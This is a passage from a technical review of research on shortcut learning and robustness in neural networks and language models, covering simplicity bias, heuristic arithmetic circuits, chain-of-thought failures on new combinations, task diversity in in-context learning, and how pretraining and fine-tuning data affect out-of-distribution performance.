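The preference for simple features can lower accuracy even on data like the training data. When the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%, the networks still used the simple one and scored about 95%. They were capable of learning the complex features, since they did so and reached 100% when the simple feature was absent.

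Shah and colleagues conjecture that shortcuts in real data are simple too, which would connect these results to brittleness. But simplicity is hard to define for real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data for this reason, and offer a more rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity can't explain why a classifier favours one linear feature over another, as one did in their experiment.

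### Several shortcuts at once

Real data usually contains more than one shortcut, and breaking the link between only one of them and the label can make some answers worse. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) derived a rule for this effect in a linear model whose cues are independent given the label. With unlimited data, a cue that is right in a fraction q of the training examples adds ln(q / (1 − q)) to the score when it points to the right answer and subtracts the same amount when it misleads.

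Suppose the wording of a review reveals the reviewer's opinion 90% of the time (a contribution of 2.20), the director's name matches that opinion 95% of the time (2.94), and the use of "film" rather than "movie" matches it 85% of the time (1.73). Suppose also that in one review the wording is clear but the director's name points to the wrong opinion.

| Training data | "Film" cue helps | "Film" cue misleads |
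|---|---|---|
| Both links present | 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.73 = 0.99, right | 2.20 − 2.94 − 1.73 = −2.47, wrong |
| "Film" link broken | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, wrong | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, wrong |

Breaking the "film" link has turned a right answer into a wrong one, because one shortcut had been partly cancelling out another. Alavi proved that accuracy on the worst group never falls as more links are broken, but that accuracy on other groups can fall. Experiments with image networks showed the same pattern.

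Training settings also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut. The networks learned colour first and came to rely mainly on the digit's shape only later. Adding noise to the images increased reliance on colour, while updating the network on smaller batches of examples reduced it. Their theory predicts the effect of batch size, but it assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the shortcut and the true feature.

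### From small models to language models

These theories fit fine-tuning better than pretraining. Fine-tuning BERT on a labelled dataset may repeat the same examples several times, and the label usually follows from the text. In MultiNLI, the lexical overlap rule tested by HANS gives the right answer in 89% of the examples where it applies. That is close to the value at which the film classifier failed, but the comparison is only suggestive because BERT is far from linear.

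In pretraining, the same text can continue in many ways, so no feature determines the next token and the loss can't reach zero. Max-margin arguments therefore don't apply directly. The simplest explanation fits better, because any regularity that improves the prediction lowers the loss. This explanation would also help explain why models do better on common tasks and likely answers.

Pretraining may also change which features are simple. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity in the raw input, but a pretrained model already has its own representation of a sentence. If subject and object are easy to read from that representation, the model may learn to use them in fine-tuning as readily as a single word. This could be why RoBERTa did better than BERT on HANS after the same fine-tuning, but the theories don't establish it.

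*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions during training with simple heuristics, such as how often a word follows the few words before it and how close its meaning is to the context. These heuristics correlate with one another, so it is hard to tell which one a model's predictions reflect.

A model's answers may also match a heuristic's without the model using it, because a better method often gives the same answers. Looking inside the model doesn't by itself show which method it uses. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, but the probe may succeed even if the rest of the model doesn't use that information. To find out whether the information matters, researchers have to change the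 activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used such interventions to study how four open-weight models, including Llama-3-8B, complete prompts like "226 − 68 =" without a chain of thought. In a method called activation patching, they ran a model on one problem, saved its activations, and copied these, one component at a time, into a run on a second problem. If the model's answer shifted towards that of the first problem, the component mattered.

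In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers explain most of the model's arithmetic. Many of them responded to a recognizable pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the model's scores for answers in that range. Others responded to a property of one of the numbers, such as being even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

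Rules this coarse can still combine to give an exact answer. For 226 − 68, a rule that the result is from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule that two even numbers have an even difference leaves 16 of them, and a rule for the last digit leaves only 158, 168 and 178. A narrow enough range would leave only 158. The model adds up the support from all the rules and outputs the number with the most support, rather than eliminating candidates one by one.

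The researchers tested this account by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. It fell much further when they switched off the neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem. The model can therefore be using a rule even if removing that rule alone has a modest effect, because other rules can support the same answer.

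Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct number slightly less support in total, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. In Pythia-6.9B, whose training checkpoints are public, the rules developed gradually and already accounted for most of the arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint studied. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method.

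All four models are old by 2026 standards, and all represent a number such as 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that processes numbers digit by digit might work differently. They also chose the types of rule themselves, so they could have missed patterns that people don't easily recognize.

### Comparing quantities with units

Newer models show a similar pattern on another task. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A general method would convert both quantities to the same unit. A shortcut would compare the numbers and the units separately, then weigh the two results against each other. In this example, 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit.

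The models did well when the quantities were far apart but much worse when they were close. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B favoured each answer. For close comparisons of metric lengths, the true difference in size explained only 2% of the variation. Two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%.

This evidence is correlational, so Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations. They located the parts that corresponded to the difference in numbers and the difference in units, and replaced them with activations from other questions. The answers changed as the two-cue account predicted more often than they changed as the alternative accounts predicted in similar tests. But replacing activations that represented the two converted quantities also produced the predicted change more often than chance. They acknowledge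 that the model may therefore do exact conversion alongside the cruder comparison.

### Answers that flip

In *Fragile Reasoning* (April 2026), Han, Rizk and Santosh applied similar methods to the rewritten problems described earlier. They reported results for 677 GSM8K problems after changing either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the altered version.

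| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Answers recovered by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

These rates leave out answers that changed from wrong to right, so they don't measure loss of accuracy. In GSM-Symbolic, new names slightly raised Llama-3-8B's score. A model given "5 dollars" may also write its answer in a different format, which a strict check could mark wrong.

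For the last column, the researchers took 60 cases per model in which altering the problem had turned a right answer wrong. They copied activations from the run on the original problem into the run on the altered one, layer by layer. In Llama-3-8B this usually restored the right answer. They conclude that its failures are concentrated in a few identifiable layers, while those of the other two models are spread across many.

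The success in Llama-3-8B is good evidence that the copied activations affect the answer. The failures in the other models are harder to interpret. If the researchers patched the positions where the wording differed, patching the earliest layers should have nearly restored the original problem and therefore the original answer. But changing a number's format can change the number of tokens, so the token positions in the two versions may not have matched.

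In another test, the researchers switched off one component at a time. When they switched off the feed-forward part of each layer of Qwen2.5-7B in turn, at least one layer's removal restored the right answer in 29 of the 60 cases. But with 28 layers to try, some of these answers might have changed after any disturbance. Applying equally large random changes would show how many.

Failures weren't easy to repair even when their location was known. The best method, which added a fixed correction to the activations, recovered 12.2% of flips in Llama-3-8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% in Mistral-7B.

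### Whether enough heuristics make a general method

One could accept all this evidence and still argue that the models have a general method. Written addition also consists of small rules, namely a table of digit sums and a rule for carrying. If one rule narrows the result to a range of ten numbers and another gives the last digit, together they determine the result exactly. Nikankin and colleagues agree that heuristics could be enough for predicting legal moves in Othello, and cite a model that does this using many of them. They disagree for arithmetic, because no single heuristic is likely to cover all possible results.

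*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model as a "motley mix of mechanisms", in which general methods and shallow heuristics run side by side. A model may therefore have a general method that its heuristics sometimes override. High accuracy on a wide range of problems can't show whether the general method or the heuristics produced the answers.

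The two views do make different predictions.

| Test | Separate partial rules | One general method |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers longer than any in training | Accuracy collapses where the rules run out | Accuracy falls only gradually, as more steps allow more slips |
| Pattern of errors | Errors cluster where cues conflict | Errors follow the number and difficulty of the steps |
| Switching off one component | Only the problems that match its rule suffer | All problems that need the same step suffer |

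The knockout results in the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied favour partial rules, as do the errors on close comparisons in Qwen3 and Olmo 3. The test with longer numbers would be the most decisive, but it requires knowing what was in the training data. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers short enough to be single tokens, so their experiments don't show how far the rules extend.

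The answer may also differ for models that reason in writing. In sample answers examined by Sasaki and colleagues, a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B often converted the units explicitly before comparing them, but sometimes used a quicker method when the difference was large. Each written step could still depend on partial rules while the steps together follow a general method. Testing this would require intervening on individual steps of a chain of thought, which outsiders can do only with open-weight models.

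## Experiments that vary the training data

The most direct way to learn whether diverse data makes models more robust is to train several models that differ only in their data and compare them on the same test. Looking inside a model can show which rule it uses, but not whether other training data would have led it to a better one. "More diverse" can mean several things, though, and many experiments change more than one of them at once.

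### What can change when a dataset changes

Suppose a developer has 10,000 film reviews from one website and wants a classifier that also works on reviews from elsewhere. The developer could change the data in at least five ways.

| Property | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Collect another 10,000 reviews from the same website |
| Number of sources | Replace half of the reviews with newspaper reviews |
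| Variety within a source | Keep the website and the total, but cover more directors and genres |
| Quality | Remove advertisements and wrongly labelled reviews |
| Overlap with the test | Add reviews from the website that will supply the test |

The effects of more diverse training data, better-quality text and greater similarity to the test data are hard to separate. Adding newspaper reviews to the training data adds a source, but these reviews are probably also better edited, and they are more similar to the test data if the test consists of magazine reviews. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa had the same problem.

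More varied data also weakens a model's reliance on a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation behind that shortcut. In the worked example of gradient descent, adding reviews of more genres by fans of the same director would not help, because the director's name would still predict the reviewer's opinion.

### Step-by-step reasoning trained from scratch

The best-controlled experiments use small models and artificial data, because the researchers then know everything the model has seen. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to transform strings of letters. The operation "rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The operation "move" takes the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A typical problem gives a string and two operations. The model writes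 the result of the first operation, as a simple chain of thought, and then the answer. For APPL with rotate and then move, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

The models were perfect on combinations of operations that they had seen in training. The table shows what happened with a new combination.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
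| Rotate–rotate, rotate–move, move–rotate | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–move, move–rotate, move–move | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–move | Move–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Move–rotate | Rotate–move | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the model did the first step correctly but gave a wrong answer. In the last two, it wrote the wrong intermediate string but still got the answer right, because rotating and moving give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model copied the most similar combination from its training data, and that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside that data.

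The copying is real, but the training data made it hard to avoid. In the first row, every training problem that includes a move ends with a string that has been rotated once and moved once. As in the example of the stars and moons, a model could therefore learn the wrong rule, "if there is a move, do one of each", and never make a mistake in training. On move–move problems, that rule works only on strings like ANAN, where rotating and moving have the same effect. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the table.

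Zhao and colleagues also tried an operation that reverses the string. Reversing and then moving gives a different result from moving and then reversing, so this shortcut no longer works. Models trained on three of the four combinations got 9% to 10% of the answers right on the fourth. Models trained on one order and tested on the opposite one got no answers right. Removing one shortcut helped only a little, perhaps because many other narrow rules still fit three combinations.

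Changes in length caused equally complete failures. Models trained on four-letter strings got 100% of four-letter problems right and none of those with two, three, five or six letters. Given IGLLQ, for example, a model answered with the four-letter TYYV instead of TYYDV. A model trained only on two-step problems also failed on one-step problems, and padded its reasoning toward the usual length.

Zhao and colleagues improved a model's performance on unfamiliar text lengths by joining the training texts together and cutting them into segments, which exposed the model to a range of lengths. Padding every text to the same length with blanks did not help. This is small but direct evidence that variety in the training data can make a model more robust to the feature that varies.

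The format tests are harder to interpret. The researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the problem, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens. But in one of their examples, the deleted token is one of the two operations, which changes the right answer and the number of steps as well as the format. Tests with unseen letters have a similar weakness, because letters are arbitrary symbols to a model trained from scratch. It can't infer which letter comes 13 places after one that never appeared in its training data.

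Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on a few examples of the missing combination. A share of 0.015% was enough for it to learn the combination quickly. They reasonably describe this as a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. But learning the move operation from scratch would presumably take more examples, so it seems more likely that the model already had the operation and only needed to learn when to apply it twice.

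### Whether tiny models represent large ones

The first version of the paper drew wide attention and some sharp criticism. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason. Goedecke also argues that following a fixed series of operations is computation, whereas reasoning means choosing between approaches and abandoning wrong ones. The paper also lacks a comparison with people, who reason badly outside their own fields too.

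A revised version largely answers the objection about size. Models trained from scratch with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters failed in the same way. The researchers also fine-tuned two much larger pretrained models on two-step problems. The table gives the percentage of problems for which both the reasoning and the answer were correct.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in fine-tuning | 100 | 100 |
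| New combination of known operations | 8.5 | 0.01 |
| One step instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps instead of two | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5% of tokens disturbed | 32.3 | 10.0 |

So broad pretraining didn't protect these models from the effects of narrow fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning was very narrow and very long, with about three million examples (24,000 steps of 128 examples each). Before fine-tuning, the models gave random answers, so they learned the notation and its limited use at the same time. More parameters wouldn't help a model determine which of several rules the researchers intended. We can't tell from these results how a large model would do after fine-tuning on hundreds of operations and many lengths.

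Goedecke's point about computation is still valid. The task gives a model no reason to check its work or try another approach, which current reasoning models often do. The early version of the paper also described a Gemini model that correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal one. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, answered that question correctly.

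The lack of a human comparison matters less for the simplest tests, because someone who can move the first letter of a four-letter word to the end can surely do the same with a five-letter word. But that person has also seen words of many lengths and solved many other puzzles, and Zhao and colleagues kept that kind of broad experience out of the training data.

### How many tasks a model needs to see

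The letter experiments fix the number of operations at two or three. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks from very few to about a million while keeping the amount of training data constant.

Each task was a linear rule with eight hidden numbers, w. An input x also consists of eight numbers, and the output is

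y = w · x + noise

The model sees up to 16 pairs of x and y from one task and has to predict y for each new x, which is a form of in-context learning. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks for training, then tested the model on new tasks drawn in the same way.

There are two good ways to solve such problems. One is to memorize the M training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt. With noise variance σ², the weight of task i is proportional to

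exp[ −Σ (y − wᵢ · x)² / (2σ²) ]

This is the best possible method for the training tasks. The other method, ridge regression, fits a new rule to the examples and doesn't depend on the training tasks at all. When each input is a single number, its estimate is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose a model was trained on only two tasks, with w = 1 and w = 3, and is then given a new one with w = 2.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every example have x = 1 and y = 2.4, and let σ² be 0.25, as in the main experiments.

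| Number of examples | Estimate from memorized tasks | Estimate from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.34 |

The memorizing method becomes more certain of the wrong task as examples accumulate, while ridge regression approaches the right answer.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the memorizing method, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it moved gradually towards ridge regression, and at around 32,000 it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks. Every model was trained on 128 million sequences, which is about two million per task with 64 tasks and about 3,900 per task with 32,768. Because the quantity of data didn't change, the improvement must come from the number of tasks.

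The researchers also increased the amount of training data while keeping the tasks the same. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data made the model rely more on memorized tasks and do worse on new ones. Above the threshold, more data brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would still have given a lower training loss. More data of the same kind can thus help or hurt, depending on how varied the data already is.

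The threshold depends on the model and the problem. A smaller model needed only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, probably because it had less room to memorize them. Enlarging the smaller model raised its threshold, while widening the main model had no effect. Doubling the length of w from 8 to 16 numbers, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time. This increase is modest compared with the number of tasks needed to cover all possible rules, which grows exponentially with the length of w.

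This is the best evidence that diversity, separate from quantity, can produce a general method, but it is limited. The new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks, so a model that passes can handle new linear rules but might fail on curved ones. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a language corpus, as Raventós and colleagues point out, and they suggest only that a moderate variety of tasks might be enough in language too.

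Their result suggests that the training data in the letter experiments may have been too narrow. A model trained on only two operations and three combinations might well fall back on what it has memorized. The threshold for linear rules can't be applied to strings of letters, but researchers could look for one there by training models on ten, a hundred and a thousand operations and testing each model on combinations it hasn't seen.

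### Changing the whole pretraining corpus

Experiments on real text can't control the data this closely, so researchers usually compare entire corpora. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six corpora, which ranged from general web pages to nothing but computer code. They found that a model's loss on its own type of text predicts its loss on another type:

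L_test ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

E_train is the lowest loss that a model could reach on its training text with unlimited size and data, and E_test is the loss it would then have on the test text. K and κ are constants fitted to the results. If κ is above 1, equal reductions in training loss bring smaller and smaller reductions in test loss. With K = 1 and κ = 2, for example, reducing the training loss from 1 above E_train to 0.5 above it lowers the test loss by 0.75, but reducing it by another 0.5 lowers the test loss by only 0.25.

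The curves from mostly English corpora to code showed diminishing returns, so further improvement on English eventually did little for code. Multiple-choice tests often showed growing returns instead, with κ below 1. The predicted lowest loss on another corpus also stayed well above what a model could reach by training on that corpus directly, even for corpora that seem alike, such as SlimPajama and the SmolLM corpus.

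Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied what determines this type of curve. The choice of corpus moved the curve far more than the model's design or size. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, had a minor effect, and the context length, learning rate and several other training settings had almost none. Even removing duplicate texts from one corpus, The Pile, shifted the curve slightly. One set of models trained by others didn't fit this pattern, possibly because those models connect their first and last layers differently.

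Their detailed results suggest why the corpus matters. The next table shows the loss (lower is better) of three Llama models with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, C4 is a more general collection of web pages, and The Pile combines many kinds of sources (here without copyrighted material). MMLU and ARC-Easy consist of exam questions, while HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense.

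| Corpus | General text | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

The first two models did equally well on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu had a lower average loss on five tests (these four and a harder version of ARC), at 4.04 compared with 4.78. MMLU accounts for more than four fifths of that difference, and the model trained on C4 was slightly better on the two common-sense tests. So the advantage of FineWeb-Edu probably comes from its resemblance to exam material, its quality, or both. The model trained on The Pile, which was deliberately built from many sources, had the best score on general text but not on any of these tests.

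Mayilvahanan and colleagues are right that training data matters more than model design for this relationship. But swapping one corpus for another changes sources, quality and overlap all at once, and these results don't support the more specific claim that the most diverse corpus is best. The tests also measure general knowledge, and none compares a familiar version of a task with an unfamiliar one.

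### What image models had already shown

The idea that diverse data makes models robust owes much to research on CLIP, the image and text model mentioned earlier. CLIP did unusually well on shifted images, but it differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. Fang and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately, including training set size, the use of language and the training objective, and concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite this work as a reason to study the role of data in language models.

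The image classifiers that Andreassen and colleagues studied lost most of their effective robustness by the end of fine-tuning, though the amount depended on the test. They lost all of it on ImageNetV2, whose photographs were collected in the same way as the original ImageNet's. They kept some of it on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

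Researchers tried several ways to preserve the robustness that models gain from pretraining. One possible explanation for its loss during fine-tuning was catastrophic forgetting, so they mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. This reduced the drop in a model's ImageNet accuracy as it learned a new task: accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, rather than to 39%, but effective robustness was no better. A model can therefore stay fairly accurate on its pretraining task and still lose the robustness that came with pretraining.

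Their evidence on diversity is weaker than their summary suggests, because the more varied pretraining collections were also larger. They isolated the effect of quantity by taking random samples of different sizes from a single collection, and found that more images alone raised the peak in robustness during fine-tuning, up to a point. This experiment did not isolate the effect of diversity.

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained classifiers on different versions of a dataset and then fine-tuned them on about 130,000 wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. They used new photographs from the same cameras for the in-distribution test and photographs from other cameras for the shifted test.

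| Pretraining data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 25,000 images instead of the full set | Lower, but clearly better than no pretraining |
| 5,000 images | About the same as no pretraining |
| ImageNet's 1,000 labels merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| The labels merged into 5 | Lower, but still better than no pretraining |
| Four times as many classes, same total number of images | No difference |
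| A third as many subclasses within each class, same total | No difference |
| Only objects or only animals | No difference between the two |
| Computer-generated fractal patterns | Much lower than with photographs, but better than no pretraining |

The quantity of pretraining data had the largest effect, and variety within a source had almost none. Quantity also seems to stop mattering at some point, because CLIP models pretrained on 400 million images fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Realistic generated images worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images, but slightly less well at a million.

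This seems to contradict both Fang and colleagues and the results on linear rules, possibly because Ramanujan and colleagues never made their data very narrow. Even their least varied dataset contained dozens of kinds of things photographed in many places, and they note that repeating a single image would be different. If diversity matters only up to a threshold, all their natural datasets may have been above it. Fang and colleagues also studied models that classify images without fine-tuning, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues tested models after fine-tuning.

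The results also come mainly from one test. On fMoW-WILDS, a set of satellite images, pretraining didn't change the line after fine-tuning. The wildlife models kept their advantage as fine-tuning went on, whereas the models Andreassen and colleagues studied lost theirs.

### Failures that pretraining can and can't repair

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), the study of 55 pretrained image models mentioned earlier, offers a way to reconcile some of these results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a fine-tuned model fails on new data. The model may extrapolate poorly because the new inputs have features that the fine-tuning data lacked, or the fine-tuning data may be biased, meaning that it rewards a shortcut. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with poor extrapolation but not with bias.

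The linear classifier of film reviews shows why this could happen, because each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature. If no review in the fine-tuning data has a star rating, that feature is always zero, so its weight stays where pretraining left it and the classifier can still use star ratings in new reviews. But the director's name appears throughout the fine-tuning data, so training keeps adjusting its weight. After enough steps, that weight depends much more on the fine-tuning data than on its starting value.

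The rule fits much of the evidence from images. Pretrained models kept part of their advantage on drawings and unusual viewpoints, which require extrapolation. Pretraining also helped with new camera locations, which bring unfamiliar backgrounds. The advantage disappeared on ImageNetV2, which contains little that is new in kind. The rule also fits the letter experiments if the failures of the fine-tuned 8- and 14-billion-parameter models came from shortcuts that the fine-tuning data rewarded.

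Other results fit less well. The satellite test includes images from later years, which should require some extrapolation, but pretraining made no difference. The results on HANS are a more important exception for language models. The word-overlap shortcut works on MultiNLI, so it is a bias in the fine-tuning data. Yet RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did much better on HANS than BERT after the same fine-tuning, so the extra pretraining seems to have helped with this bias.

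Pretraining may have made it easier for RoBERTa to use information about who did what to whom. The linear example doesn't include this effect, because its features are fixed and only their weights change. The rule of thumb is therefore a useful first guess, but it isn't enough to determine whether broader pretraining will remove a particular shortcut.

### Whether broad data only makes more inputs familiar

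A sceptic could argue that broad data raises scores on shifted tests without making models more robust. If a corpus contains sketches, sketches are no longer out-of-distribution, and a good score on them shows only that the model has seen similar things before. Someone who uses the model may not care about the difference, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the model will handle something no one has seen before.

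Some evidence supports the sceptic. The models trained on English improved less and less on code, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that developers should include the types of text they care about in the training data. FineWeb-Edu's large advantage on MMLU also seems to come from familiar material.

The most direct experiment is to remove everything that resembles the test data from the training data and train the model again. In the wildlife experiments, for example, models pretrained only on ImageNet's objects, such as furniture and vehicles, were as robust on new wildlife cameras as models pretrained only on its animals. The separation wasn't perfect, but in a sample relabelled by experts, only 1.1% of the images showed both an object and an animal. The benefit of pretraining therefore can't have come mainly from familiarity with animals.

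Two studies of CLIP removed test-like images on a larger scale and reached different conclusions. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2024) removed the training images that most resembled the shifted tests, until CLIP's data was no closer to those tests than ImageNet is. The retrained model did worse on some tests, but its overall performance stayed high. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed whole styles, so that a model trained on natural photographs never saw a drawing or painting. The study found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on the missing styles depends on having seen them in training.

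These findings are compatible. Removing the closest matches to a test sketch leaves many other sketches from which a model can learn what sketches are like, while removing all sketches leaves none. CLIP can apparently generalize from some sketches to quite different ones, but it generalizes much less well from photographs alone to sketches. The benefit of broad data does not come only from near-copies of test images, but much of it seems to require some training examples of each general type of input.

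The work on linear rules is the clearest counterexample to the sceptic's view, because the test tasks were new and the model learned a method that no longer depended on the particular training tasks. But the benefit extended only to tasks from the same family as those in training.

There is less evidence for language models. The closest recent experiment, the comparison of three late-pretraining mixtures for Olmo 3 described earlier, found no sign that a more even mixture made answers more stable, but it covered only the last part of pretraining and one type of disturbance. A better test would train several models on the same number of tokens, of similar quality, drawn from one, ten or a hundred sources. It would remove text resembling the test questions from every corpus, then compare the models on matched sets of questions, such as one about Wikipedia articles and one about Amazon reviews.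 If models trained on more sources lost less accuracy from one set to the other, the diversity of their data would be the likely reason.

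## Experiments that change training after pretraining

RoBERTa's good results on HANS seem to contradict the rule of thumb that pretraining can't repair a bias in the fine-tuning data. Experiments that change the fine-tuning data offer an explanation, and others test whether developers can make a model more robust after pretraining.

### Learning from a few exceptions

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argued that pretrained models learn from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. They counted 727 pairs in MultiNLI in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but the label is not "entailment".

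Removing the non-entailment pairs with the highest word overlap from the training data lowered every model's accuracy on HANS, while removing equally many random examples did no harm. After 6.4% of the training data had been removed in this way, most pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining.

Tu and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps a model learn from rare patterns but doesn't let it extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Removing 6.4% of MultiNLI deletes about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, and makes word overlap a more reliable sign of entailment. A model trained on the altered data therefore also gains more from using the shortcut.

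Rare exceptions don't always help. In a second task, models judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. The challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

| Model | HANS, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI | PAWS, after fine-tuning on Quora questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base without pretraining | 49.9% | 40.6% |
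| BERT Base | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| RoBERTa Base | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 77.1% | 39.5% |

The Quora data contains only 247 exceptions of this kind, and they are harder to learn from. When the researchers fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 challenge examples, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, which has longer and more complex sentences.

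Adding data from related tasks raised BERT Base's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 exceptions from the Quora data eliminated most of this gain, but removing 228 random examples did not. The extra data seems to have helped mainly by making it easier for the model to learn from the exceptions already in the Quora data. It also improved BERT Base's score on HANS, but not RoBERTa's.

Longer fine-tuning helped too. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, so a developer who stopped when the ordinary test score levelled off would stop too early. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found a related problem in image classifiers, where validation data with very few exceptions to the spurious correlation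 is an unreliable guide to which model is most robust.

The result of the 2020 study still matters to anyone who fine-tunes a language model on a narrow dataset, although the models it tested are now mainly of historical interest and current models often do these tasks from a prompt.

### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers whose lower layers turn an input into features and whose last layer turns those features into an answer. For a new task, the last layer usually starts with random weights, and full fine-tuning changes all the layers at once.

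Suppose the right output is 2(x₁ + x₂), and pretraining has already produced the useful feature x₁ + x₂. The model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ start at 1 and the last layer's weight, v, starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero. Training with very small steps gives the following results.

| Training method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Output for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
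|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All layers at once | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The right output is 2 in both cases. All three methods fit the fine-tuning data, but training all layers at once gives the wrong output when only x₂ is present. This method changes b₁ along with v, while b₂ stays the same because x₂ never appears in the fine-tuning data. Training the last layer first avoids this because it leaves no error, so b₁ keeps its pretrained value.

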